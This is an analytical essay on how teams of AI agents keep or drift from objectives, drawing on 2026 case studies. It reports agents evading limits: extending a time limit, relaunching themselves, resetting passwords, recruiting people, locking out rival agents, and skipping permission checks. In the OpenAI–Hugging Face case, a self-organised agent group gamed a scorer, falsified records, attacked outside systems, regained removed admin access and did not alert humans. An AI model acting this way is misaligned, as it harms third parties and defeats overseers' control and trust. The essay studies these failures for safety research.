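Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026) describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. The agents produced 100,000 lines of code over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler can build a working version of the Linux operating system for three types of processor, though it needs some help from an existing compiler for one of them.

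Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, put the objective in a prompt file, and an endless loop like Ralph started every session with that file. This removed the risk of losing the objective as one session passed it to the next. Each agent went through about 125 sessions. If the objective had passed between them only by copying, and each copy had been 98% reliable, it would have survived in only about 8% of such chains.

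There was no orchestrator. An agent claimed a task by writing a small file to a shared folder, which prevented other agents from taking that task. Each session began in a clean environment with no memory, so Carlini told the agents to update their progress notes frequently. Agents stuck on a bug often kept lists of failed approaches. A new agent usually took up the most obvious remaining problem.

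Carlini intervened mainly by changing the agents' surroundings. Most of the effort went into tests, because an agent with a faulty test would solve the wrong problem. When new features began to break old ones, Carlini added automatic checks that blocked such changes. The agents got stuck again when they reached the Linux kernel. All 16 fixed the same bug and overwrote one another's work, even though each had its own context.

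Carlini then wrote a new test that compiled most of the kernel with GCC, an established compiler, and only the remaining files with the agents' compiler, so each agent could look for faults in different files. The objective had not changed, but the agents could make no progress toward it until a person found a way to divide the work.

### A web browser built by planners and workers

Cursor's browser project ran about 2,000 agents at once at its peak, according to Willison's interview *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (2026). Lin chose the objective. After a single agent had failed, Cursor tried a group of equal agents that claimed tasks in a shared file. Agents failed to release their claims, and 20 of them accomplished about as much as two or three.

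A different claiming method reduced the delays, but Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026) that the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, so the project went for long periods without progress. All the agents could see the shared state, but none took responsibility for the whole browser.

Cursor solved most of this by separating roles. In the final design, a root planner is responsible for the user's entire request and writes no code. It can delegate parts of the project to subplanners. Each worker receives a single task and no information about the larger system, then returns a report with its results, concerns and any departures from the plan. The planner reads these reports and creates further tasks. According to The Decoder, Cursor says a lone agent drifts on long jobs partly because it has to keep track of both the goal and the current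 task.

Cursor also tried to keep stored text from becoming outdated. It had agents rewrite their notes frequently instead of adding to them, summarize their work when a context filled up, and reconsider their assumptions. Rewriting removes the old patterns that seem to cause drift, but each rewrite could also alter the objective. Cursor introduced these measures together, so their separate effects are unknown. In January 2026, Lin wrote that the system still needed periodic fresh starts to combat drift.

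The final system ran for a week without human intervention and reached about 1,000 code changes an hour. But people changed the instructions considerably between runs. An early version settled on a design that could not grow into a full browser, and agents used outside software libraries although they were supposed to build the browser from scratch. The instructions for a later run listed the libraries that agents must not use.

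The agents in that later run also began a major restructuring that left the code badly broken, but they had it working again within a few days. The root planner's instructions gave a working browser as the goal, so this recovery is not evidence that the system as a whole had a further goal.

### The Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours

In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution that its agents had found to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that a smooth solution to the equations describing fluid motion can break down in finite time. The effort involved about 10,000 agents and took 88 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest problems* (2026).

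People chose the target. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account, which says that staff heard rumors on September 1 that two of the prize problems had been solved. They then set an unreleased model to work on every open prize problem and a few other important problems. The agents reached their solution on September 5. Writing the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and verifying it took another 17 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on related problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, complained that OpenAI started only after hearing about their work.

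An objective of this kind is unusually easy to preserve because the problem has an exact public statement that a system can give to any new agent word for word, and a proof checker can test the finished argument against it. A request for "a good web browser" has neither advantage, and Cursor had to revise its instructions repeatedly. Success on the prize problem is therefore strong evidence that thousands of agents can make progress on a fixed question for days, but much weaker evidence that they would preserve a vague objective.

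### Eighty agents and one game

Anthropic tested vaguer objectives in August 2026 by asking swarms of 10 to 80 agents to build a fantasy browser game. Each swarm had 12 hours, a forum and a shared code repository. The researchers compared five models and three prompts. One prompt told the agents to form teams, another specified which teams to form, and the third made one agent chief executive and required the others to follow its assignments.

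Agents proposed changes through pull requests, which become part of the shared game only when someone merges them. The share of merged requests fell as swarms grew, and the models differed sharply:

| Model | Merging of pull requests | Work on shared files |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | Very low share merged; 876 opened by 80 agents, few closed | Agents changed the same files, often in conflicting ways |
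| Opus 4.6 | Very low share merged; 980 opened by 80 agents, few closed | Agents changed the same files, often in conflicting ways |
| Opus 4.8 | Most merged | Very little; agents mostly kept to their own files |
| Mythos Preview | Most merged | Very little; agents mostly kept to their own files |
| Sonnet 5 | Most merged | Relatively high |

Agents running the older models kept working on their own parts but made little progress toward the common objective. Eighty agents running Opus 4.6 opened about 12 requests each, but conflicting requests were often abandoned, and much of the work never made it into the game. Even the swarms that merged most of their work produced bad games, with confusing interfaces and a pace unsuited to human players.

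Anthropic's three prompts made little difference, whereas separate roles had helped greatly at Cursor. One possible reason is that Anthropic's prompts only described the roles, while Cursor built its division of labor into the system, with separate planners and workers and a fixed route for reports. The two companies also used different models and judged success differently, so the reason remains uncertain.

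### Model, stored text or loop

None of these projects varied the loop, the stored text and the model under controlled conditions, but the available evidence suggests that each contributes to the result in a different way.

The loop accounts for most of the continued activity. Carlini prompted the agents to work until the compiler was perfect, but the loop would have restarted them anyway. When one agent accidentally shut down the program running its loop, its work ended. Lin's first agent had no loop and stopped whenever it believed it was finished. BabyAGI and AutoGPT also had loops, but these mostly produced more activity without much progress.

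Stored text determines the goal of the activity. Carlini's agents returned to the same prompt file in every session, and Cursor's planners followed their instructions even when the instructions led to a poor design. Lin found that prompts mattered more than the model or the surrounding program. For example, planners produced only a few tasks when asked for "many tasks", but planned much more ambitiously when asked for 20 to 100.

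The model affects whether the calls can use that text to make progress. Carlini gave the compiler project to every model in the Claude 4 series. The earlier Opus 4 models barely produced a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile real large projects, and Opus 4.6 produced one that could. Lin found that GPT-5.2 stayed focused on long tasks, while Opus 4.5 tended to stop early and take shortcuts. These comparisons are informal, but they agree with the differences that Menon and colleagues measured.

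The instruction view therefore best explains why these projects kept the same objective, and the model view explains why they succeeded in 2026 when similar loops had failed in 2023. In every long project, a person had supplied the objective. Cursor's group of equal agents came closest to having a tendency of its own as a group, since it favored small, safe changes that nobody had requested. That tendency disappeared after Cursor introduced separate roles, so it looks more like a side effect of the arrangement than a goal.

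People can stop a pipeline by ending its loop, as long as no agent can restart it. Changing the objective is less certain to redirect the pipeline, because old plans, tickets and logs may still point toward the previous objective. The models that kept buying profitable shares after their instruction changed are some evidence that an administrator should correct the prompt and also clear or correct those records.

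## How designed teams of agents deal with obstacles and resources

A saved objective brings a pipeline back to its task, but it does not determine what the agents do when their usual method is blocked or they run short of a resource. Teams whose designers chose the members and set the task are good for studying this, because an investigator can compare what the agents did with what they were asked to do. In each case it helps to know what the instruction was, which call took the unexpected step, whether any call stated that step as an aim, and whether a single agent would have done the same.

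### Magentic-One's two loops

Magentic-One is a team of agents that Microsoft Research built in 2024 for tasks involving websites, files and programs. It has an orchestrator and four workers (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024, *Magentic-One*). One worker operates a web browser, one reads files, one writes programs, and one is a terminal that runs programs without a language model. In the standard version, the orchestrator and the other three workers ran GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues later ran several copies of Magentic-One at once.

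The orchestrator works in an outer loop and an inner loop. In the outer loop, it writes a task ledger that lists the facts it has, the facts it still needs to look up or work out, and its best guesses. It then writes a plan that assigns each step to a worker.

Before each step of the inner loop, the orchestrator records in a progress ledger whether the request is complete, whether the team is repeating itself, whether it is making progress, which agent should act next, and what instruction to give that agent.

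A counter goes up whenever the answers indicate repetition or a lack of progress. Once the counter exceeds two, the orchestrator leaves the inner loop and considers what went wrong, what the team has learned and what it might do differently. It updates the task ledger, revises the plan and starts again. The program also clears every agent's context at this point, so the lessons have to be in the ledger. The process ends when the orchestrator judges the task complete, or when the team reaches a limit on attempts or time. The orchestrator then gives an answer or its best guess.

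This machinery contributes a lot to the team's success. When Fourney and colleagues replaced the orchestrator with a simpler one that only chose which agent would act next, performance fell by 31% on GAIA, a test whose questions require web searches, files and calculation.

Removing a worker from the team reduced performance by 21% to 39%, depending on the worker. The remaining agents sometimes found substitutes. When a task seemed to require running a program and the team had no programmer or terminal, the file reader read the code and predicted its output. When the file reader was missing, the team looked for an online PDF viewer. Nobody had specified either solution, but both were aimed at answering the user's question.

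The agents often repeated actions that had already failed, such as an unsuccessful web search. Fourney and colleagues used GPT-4o to label the problems in the team's logs, and this was the most common one.

### What the agents tried when blocked

Other workarounds were riskier. During development, a configuration error prevented the agents from logging in to one of the imitation websites used for testing. They kept trying until the site suspended the account, then attempted to reset its password. In other runs, the agents noticed that a test forum filled with Reddit posts was not Reddit and tried to reach the real site, but network restrictions stopped them.

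In a few cases, the agents tried to recruit people. They tried to post requests on social media and to email textbook authors, and once they drafted a freedom-of-information request to a government body. These attempts failed because the agents lacked the tools or accounts they needed, or because human observers stopped them.

The agents in such runs were given an ordinary task. Fourney and colleagues attribute the unexpected steps, such as a password reset or an email, to "the agents" collectively. But the orchestrator probably asked for these steps explicitly, because it chooses each step and words the instruction, while the browser agent turns each instruction into a single action. If so, an observer could have found the aim by reading one model call.

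Fourney and colleagues did not test whether a single agent would have tried the same things. An earlier safety test of GPT-4 shows that a single model would go along with recruiting a person, but not that it would think of doing so. GPT-4 hired a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs. The model chose on its own to tell the worker that it had a vision impairment, but Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Finds A Way* that researchers had suggested hiring someone, supplied the account and carried out the model's actions by hand.

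Better evidence comes from the long-running model that OpenAI used internally in 2026, which looked for ways around restrictions while working as a single agent. This kind of behavior therefore does not require a team.

### How a replanning rule leads to workarounds nobody specified

A rule that demands a new plan after every failure can make an unlikely method likely. Suppose a model that needs an obscure fact proposes a web search 40% of the time, a library catalog 30%, an archive 20%, a related document 8%, and writing to a stranger 2%. Suppose also that every method except writing to a stranger fails, and that each new plan has to avoid the methods that have already failed. The model's relative preferences stay the same, but the options run out:

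| Methods that have failed | Chance that the next plan is to write to a stranger |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Web search | 3.3% |
| Web search and catalog | 6.7% |
| Web search, catalog and archive | 20% |
| All four | 100% |

Magentic-One's rule is looser than this, since the orchestrator only considers what it might do differently and often repeats itself, so the chance of an unusual plan would rise more slowly. That chance would also depend on whether the model can give up. If the model were as likely to report failure as to write to a stranger, the last figure would be 50%.

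The user's instruction defines success, the program requires another attempt, and the model supplies possible methods. A designer could approve all three and still not foresee an email to a textbook author. This is a small example of Yudkowsky's point that a search through plans can find ones nobody considered.

Recruiting people is still not a goal of the whole team, because the team had no tendency to do it for its own sake. The attempts also stopped when the researchers changed the prompt, as the instruction view predicts. A single agent under the same rule would also run out of ordinary methods. One of Drexler's limits, a cap on attempts, can end the search before it reaches the drastic options.

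### The AI Scientist and its time limit

The AI Scientist is a pipeline that proposes ideas in machine learning, writes and runs experiments, and drafts papers about the results. Researchers from the company Sakana AI, the University of Oxford and the University of British Columbia built it in 2024. They limited each run of its code to two hours.

*The AI Scientist* (2024) reports that when experiments ran over the time limit, the system sometimes tried to extend it instead of making the code faster. In one case, which Dharna and colleagues reproduce, it changed the limit from two hours to four. In another run, it wrote code that relaunched itself, and the number of running programs grew until a person intervened. In a third, it saved a copy of its progress at every update and filled nearly a terabyte of storage.

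One part of the pipeline produced these steps. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), an independent assessment, explains that a programming assistant named Aider edits the experiment file, revising it up to five times. The parts that propose ideas and write papers were not needed. A single programming agent with the same file and the same limit could easily have made the same changes.

The developers described the longer limit and the relaunching script as sneaky ways to gain time. That is plausible for the longer limit, which helped the experiment finish. The other two incidents look more like programming errors, because neither the runaway programs nor the extra copies helped the experiment reach a result. The independent assessment also found many ordinary errors. The system failed to carry out five of twelve ideas, often because it kept producing faulty versions of the same code.

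The designers had placed few restrictions on the system. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), a later paper on the same system, reports the same incidents and still describes minimal isolation of the code the system runs.

### Forty-five agents that built their own tools

In Anthropic's search for software flaws, a swarm of agents with a shared task built tools that the assignment did not supply. This counts as a mild form of resource acquisition, but the agents used the tools for the assigned search, and Anthropic does not report that they sought more machines or computing time.

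The swarm was probably far less efficient than its results suggest. It used about 100,000 tokens for each of the 266 flaws it found, while the independent agents used about 310,000 for each of their 21. However, the swarm could search wherever flaws seemed easiest to find, and about half of its findings were outside the sections assigned to the independent agents.

Dividing all the swarm's tokens by the remaining half of the flaws gives about 200,000 tokens per flaw. That is still lower than 310,000, but the comparison includes only 21 flaws, so chance alone could shift the second figure by a fifth or more. Anthropic judged the two methods comparable on this narrower measure.

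The methods also differed in which flaws they found. The swarm found only 12 of the 21 that the independent agents did. The choice of model seems to have mattered as well, since a swarm running Claude Opus 4.8 found 41 flaws, compared with 266 for one running Claude Mythos Preview.

A single agent could also have built tools and concentrated on one kind of flaw after another, but it could not have learned from 44 other agents working at the same time. Anderson (2026), a strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, accepts in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that the swarm's advantage largely disappears after adjusting for tokens. Anderson still expects coordination to help more in real attacks, where many agents can act before defenders respond.

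### A queue that almost nobody got through

In the flaw search, one agent's discovery did not prevent another's. But when agents compete for something scarce, each can pursue its own assignment sensibly while the group gets little done.

Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. When the agents had no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, or about one for every 20,500 requests. Only 22 programs, each sending 30 requests a second, could produce that total in just over an hour.

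A simple model shows why each agent might send requests more often. Suppose the system accepts jobs from each agent in proportion to the requests that agent sends, and ten agents all send requests at the same rate. Each gets 10% of the places. If one agent doubles its rate, its share rises to 2/11, or about 18%. If all ten double their rates, each still gets 10%, but the system has to handle twice as many requests, and any capacity it uses for that is unavailable for jobs.

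Agents that run the same model are especially prone to this problem because they tend to respond in the same way. In an early version of Anthropic's game-building experiment, 18 of 30 agents chose the same name for their separate copies of the code. If one agent decides to send requests more often, many others probably will too.

Each agent was told to get jobs through and wrote its own program to do so. The overload came from the interaction between the agents, since a single agent in charge of all the jobs would have had no rival to outpace and could have put them in order.

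The overload resembles a goal of the whole group in one respect. The agents' joint behavior led to an outcome that none of them had been aiming at, and if an administrator blocked some of the requests, the agents might well send more. But they would do the same if each were only trying to get its own jobs through. A researcher could test the two explanations by giving the agents a forum. If the group were somehow seeking overload, the agents should use the forum to flood the system more effectively, whereas agents that were only trying to get their jobs accepted should use it to agree on turns. Anthropic proposes a forum as a possible remedy but notes that its success would depend on the prompts and the model.

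### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Anthropic based another experiment on behavior it had seen in real use. The researchers asked three agents to convert the same Python program, each to a different programming language. The agents did not know about one another at first. In each episode, all three ran the same model for four hours. The researchers ran 120 episodes per model.

With every model tested, the agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work and protected their own. Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four groups: force, where one agent locked the others out; passivity, where all but one refused to continue; truce, where all three agreed on a solution; and conflicts that remained unresolved.

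| Model | How the runs ended |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Most ended by force or never settled |
| Opus 4.8 | Mostly settled within two hours |
| Mythos Preview | Mostly settled within two hours; some went from force to a truce |
| Mythos 5 | 98% ended in a truce, sometimes after an initial lockout |

The conflicting instructions led to a fight whichever model the agents ran, but the model strongly affected how the fight ended. The two more capable Mythos models often locked out their rivals before making peace, and Anthropic warns that more capable agents can take forceful action sooner.

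The hostile aims were explicit in the reasoning of individual calls. An agent running Mythos Preview considered removing the other agents' access, and noted that this was "very aggressive" and might harm real colleagues. Agents that reached a truce often apologized, removed their harmful code and asked for a human to step in.

Such a conflict needs more than one agent. A single agent would have had no opponent if given one of the three instructions, and would have seen the contradiction in its context if given all three. But the system as a whole had no common aim, only three incompatible aims that each came from an instruction.

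Some of the truces are harder to explain by instructions alone. In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents agreed to test which language produced the fastest program and to keep that program. The agent assigned to Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favor Rust, and reminded itself not to be caught choosing them for that reason. The losing agents accepted the result and gave up the tasks their users had set.

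In those runs, the agents followed a procedure they had invented instead of two of the three original instructions. This was a joint decision that nobody had assigned, and a user who saw only the finished program would not know why it was in the wrong language. The procedure was not a goal of the team as a whole in the strict sense, because the agents proposed it and agreed to it in writing.

Agents have also fought over resources without being designed as a team. The system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which covers the models' abilities and risks, describes a faulty setup in which independent Mythos 5 agents had to share resources (Anthropic, 2026). Many shut down other agents' programs and tried to protect their own. Nobody had given them conflicting tasks, so competition for the shared resources was enough to cause the conflict.

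### Accounts, computing time and money

Magentic-One's agents failed partly because they had no accounts to post from. In 2026, more capable agents created accounts themselves. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a security exercise in July. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

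One agent created several online accounts and left instructions for reusing them. Later agents, in separate runs of the same exercise, found the instructions and used the accounts, even though AISI had not connected the runs. A public website served as shared storage, much like the progress notes that Carlini's agents left for their successors.

AISI attributes the behavior to persistence in the assigned task. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the exercise appear unsolvable within the agent's limits. The prompt is only part of the explanation, because some agents crossed the limits even when they had everything they needed. AISI had also deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developers' filters against misuse.

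A single agent began most of this activity, which favors the model view. But a study of single agents would miss the reuse of accounts. An agent can inherit an account without having any tendency to create one, and removing the agent that created the account does not remove the account. Still, all the agents worked on the same exercise, so a shared instruction can explain why they found the same resources useful. The OpenAI agents that gathered resources in July 2026 were not a designed team either.

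*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's summary of an Anthropic document, describes a case of excess permissions involving an actual orchestrator and workers. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started workers with their permission checks turned off, and one worker deleted a large number of jobs.

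Anthropic believes that the worker meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake. It cannot confirm this because its monitoring did not cover the agents, and staff noticed the problem only after the deletion. A single agent with the same permissions could have made the same mistake. The team had more power than it needed because nobody had revisited an old instruction, and each new worker received that power automatically. This resembles the earlier example of a shared memory in which past approvals become precedents, except that here all the excess power came from a single stored text.

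There is even less evidence about whether agent teams seek money. Most of it comes from simulated markets where earning money is the assigned task, such as an Anthropic pricing game in which agents agreed on minimum prices. Profit-seeking in such a game is weak evidence about whether a research or programming team would try to obtain funds that its task did not call for.

Developers have also done little to look for such behavior. Anderson found only two kinds of multi-agent evaluation in developers' system cards, a simulated vending business and some basic tests of ability in the card for Claude Opus 5. Neither removes a resource that a team has gathered beyond its needs and checks whether the team regains it by another route. The incidents of 2026 don't show this either, because AISI ended its runs within an hour of the alarm, and Anthropic introduced controls that would very likely have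 prevented the workers from skipping their permission checks. Both responses were sensible, but as a result nobody observed what the agents would have done after losing the accounts or permissions.

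## The July 2026 case of separate OpenAI agents that organized themselves

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated from one another found a way to communicate and broke into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had planned this group, but unlike the designed teams, it left a record of what agents do after losing access. The agents created whatever organization they had, since no orchestrator had split a task among them and no program passed results between them. The case is therefore closer to a natural test of the emergence view than any experiment so far.

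OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarizes the company's own investigation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives an outside account from the same day. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

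### Impossible tasks and long budgets

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 security tasks. In each task, an agent receives a program with a specified flaw and must use it to retrieve hidden data called the flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task and its own budget, which limited how long it could work. Some agents ran for days.

About 95% of the agents that later formed the group ran an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and collaboration, among other abilities. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do.

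Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks the group discussed. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken through the specified flaw. Only 22% of the tasks were unsolved, so either the estimate is too high or models had reached some flags by unintended routes.

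Agents that could reason for longer were also more likely to join. About 1,200 agents joined, at most 6% of the total if OpenAI launched at least 20,000. The group consisted largely of agents that had plenty of time and assignments they could not finish, so it is weak evidence about how agents behave when they can finish their work.

### A founder and its successor

The group's main message board began on July 8, when an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for help where other agents could read it. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted almost 1,200 messages. Another board had appeared about five hours earlier, but the agent that started the main board did not know about it, and it never attracted as many agents.

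About ten hours after the main board began, a new agent introduced itself. It had the same task as the founder and a much larger remaining budget. The founder reasoned that the newcomer could take over its research and sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects. The newcomer called the founder its predecessor in its reasoning.

The objective had changed before this handover. The founder first tried to complete one task. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to get the answer to any task, but they believed an automated scorer would also check whether they had found it in the intended way. The successor therefore took on the broader problem of finding a general way to make an illegitimate answer look legitimate.

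The successor sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, and many of those agents passed parts of the work on. Wijk and colleagues randomly sampled 30 agents and found that 9 had received work that could be traced back to the successor. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to about 50%.

In some ways the successor resembled an orchestrator, but it had only the authority that other agents chose to give it. Even in its active periods, it sent only about 10% of all assignments. By July 13, the group had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Most of this traffic was more like that of a research forum than a chain of command. Excluding files, about 53% of the messages the investigators could classify shared information or ideas, 27% were questions or requests, and only about 5% were explicit coordination.

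### Shared rules and voluntary risks

The agents developed rules for working together. An agent could declare itself the owner of a shared resource, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one case, a team's shared file disappeared and its owner stopped responding. Another agent had a copy but was reluctant to break the rule that only the owner could replace the file. It looked for a precedent, announced a countdown, and uploaded the copy when no agent vetoed the plan. The owner later returned and thanked the agent for taking over.

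These rules sometimes restrained the group. One agent asked the others for consent to email the owner of a private dataset and request access. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the first agent dropped it. At other times the rules were a formality. An agent with a riskier plan gave the others about 40 seconds to object, then went ahead.

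Useful practices spread by imitation. Two agents separately thought of making a personal mailbox. Nobody used the first, but other agents copied the second. On July 13, after one agent had accidentally posted as another, agents began signing important messages so that others could verify the sender. A later set of agents found the board after most of the original members had stopped, and they adopted signing from the text there, so the practice outlasted the runs of the agents that introduced it.

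Some members also risked their own tasks for the group. An agent's run ended when it submitted an answer, so it could not see how the scorer treated that answer. The other agents could learn something if it arranged for information to reach them afterwards, but this might make its own submission fail. Some agents recruited for these experiments, seeking out members with little budget left and pressing them to volunteer.

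Suppose a volunteer has a 2% chance of passing its task, and its experiment would raise the chances of 300 other agents by one percentage point each. The volunteer gives up 0.02 expected passes, and the other agents gain 3. An agent that counted only its own success would refuse, since it gains nothing. One volunteer weighed the decision this way in its reasoning and concluded, "Rational expected aggregate: sacrifice".

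The sacrifice was often small, because many volunteers believed they had already disqualified themselves by seeing the answer. But at least one had a very large budget left and agreed only after others urged it to. Concern for the group was common, but the agent that first proposed these experiments decided not to run its own because it judged that the risk to its task outweighed the likely benefit.

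### What the group gathered and lost

The group sought internet access, other people's login credentials, computing capacity outside OpenAI, private datasets and administrator rights on internal systems. Agents also built tools for the others to use. In some cases the agents gave no purpose in their reasoning more specific than making the group more capable.

On July 11, the attack on Hugging Face became the group's main activity. After an early success, the share of active members taking part rose from about 20% to over 90%. By that afternoon, about 60% of the board's messages and files were about the attack. In all, about 700 agents took part.

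At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large fraction of the group stopped running at the same moment, including the main coordinators of the attack. The agents had not discussed any common deadline, so Wijk and colleagues think an outside process ended these runs. Activity then fell sharply. The group may have depended on its coordinators, but the decline could also be due to the loss of many ordinary members at the same time, or to the attack having produced little that helped with the scorer.

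Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13. One considered creating a new credential, found that it lacked the necessary access, and decided to wait. Another assumed that the service was overloaded and also waited. A third reported to the board that this line of work was over. None of these agents immediately looked for another way into Hugging Face.

The agents did regain other things they had lost. In May and June, earlier agents had created a message board, and in late June they gained administrator access to an internal OpenAI system. In early July, OpenAI removed that access and erased the messages, although the people responsible did not yet understand the board's importance. New agents started another board on July 8 and had administrator access again by July 13, using different methods. On July 19, agents running a different internal model found material that earlier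 agents had left and used it to regain administrator access.

Recovery by a new route is one of the signs that distinguish a goal from a side effect. But individual agents here openly reasoned about getting access, so an observer could find the aim by reading single calls. The internal research model had also been in training while the earlier board existed, so the tendency to build such boards may have survived in the model itself. The founder did not know about the other July board, which fits this explanation because it suggests that agents running this model can have the same idea independently.

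By July 13 the group had not achieved its central aim of fooling the scorer. About 7% of the transcripts that the investigators studied contained small falsifications of an agent's own record, apparently as tests. The aim also rested on the false belief that the scorer checked how an agent had found its answer. OpenAI's version did not, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had. They had spread this belief to one another through the board and, like the traveler with a wrong map, systematically pursued an outcome based on it.

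### Two accounts of the motive

OpenAI names agents' attempts to look up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They had AI agents analyze the reasoning of 100 members that joined during the busiest hour on July 11. An agent could have several motives:

| Motive found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
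|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploration in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labor | 25 |
| Resetting the program the agent had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents or strengthening the group | 21 |

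The analysis also classified each agent by its main motive, which was the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check the classifications in detail, and they found the two motives hard to separate.

The gap between the two accounts is narrower than the firm disagreement Leech and Fraser (2026) describe in *Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack*, because OpenAI also reports that many agents continued the attack for the scorer's sake days after they had found the correct answer. The motive may also have changed, since the search for Hugging Face credentials began when the founder noticed a restricted dataset of earlier attempts at similar tasks, and the 100 agents joined two days later.

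Leech and Fraser also describe about two-thirds of the new attackers as motivated by power-seeking. That seems too strong. The figure comes from the 66 agents interested in infrastructure or credentials, but nearly all 100 also wanted information that would help them pass a test. The successor's behavior suggests that access was a means of passing the test. It hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to those running the tests, assigned agents to find out, and seemed to lose interest in the attack when they found no connection.

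The agents were trying to pass the evaluation whether they wanted task solutions or knowledge of the scorer, but the difference affects what kind of group they were. A solution to one task helps only the agents that have that task, so 700 agents looking for solutions could have been cheating separately through the same channel. Knowledge of the scorer would help all of them, which makes the attack look more like a common project.

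### What the investigators could not establish

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Their final set had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, and they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. The counts of messages and members are fairly reliable. The analysis agents traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in the collection.

Claims about the agents' motives and teamwork are less reliable. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading, so it may have made the group seem better coordinated or better intentioned than it was. It had also taken part in the incident, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them.

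The founder and its successor both called themselves PHASEONE, after their task. Wijk and colleagues at first thought the word meant a stage in one of the group's projects, and learned only on their last visit that it referred to an agent. Mistaking a coordinator for part of a plan is a serious error when the question is whether aims belong to individuals or to the group.

The investigators also had no access to the main model, so they could not run it alone on the same tasks or show it a copy of the board to see how its behavior changed. They therefore could not compare the group with a single agent, which would have been the best way to test the model view against the emergence view.

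### Whose aims were they?

The agents were assigned to retrieve a flag using the specified flaw, and the instructions warned that other methods would fail. This assignment led the agents to want to pass, but it did not call for the attack. In the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues checked for this, no agent concluded that breaking into Hugging Face was part of its task, and many noted that it was out of bounds.

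Instructions still had a large influence. OpenAI later built a test to measure how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and standing instructions. Whether a model pursues an aim that no instruction gave it can therefore depend heavily on what its instructions leave out.

Cheating and the search for access began with single agents. On May 8, before any message board existed, an agent whose task required files from the internet tried to get around the block on its internet access. The founder was also searching internal systems for useful information before it asked anyone for help. These cases support the model view. So does the computer scientist Newport's sceptical reading in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, which describes the group as many independent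 loops of prompts. Newport adds that one might expect a model tuned toward cooperation to communicate this way, and OpenAI likewise suspects that training models to work with subagents contributed.

But once the agents read one another's messages, the loops were no longer independent. Other aims made sense only because the group existed. A lone agent has no reason to find a method that works on everyone's tasks, or to gather information that arrives after its run has ended. Agents also took on aims from one another, much as cheating can spread between agents that see one another's work. One agent hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, but when another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, it treated the message as permission.

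These aims came from the group, but individual calls stated them explicitly, so they don't meet the strict definition of a goal of the whole. The growth of the attack is a better candidate. Each success attracted more agents, which produced more successes, and many agents joined without a clear idea of how the attack would help them. One agent noticed that the group had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work and away from its original tasks. The attack could grow without any agent aiming to make it larger. But this growth didn't recover after the group lost its coordinators and then its access, so it looks more like a self-reinforcing side effect than a goal.

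The case counts against some of Drexler's hopes that separate systems and critics would prevent collusion. OpenAI intended the agents to be separate, but nearly all of them ran the same model, and they found a way to communicate. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them alerted one. But nobody had given these agents the role of critic, so the case doesn't show that assigned critics would also have kept quiet.

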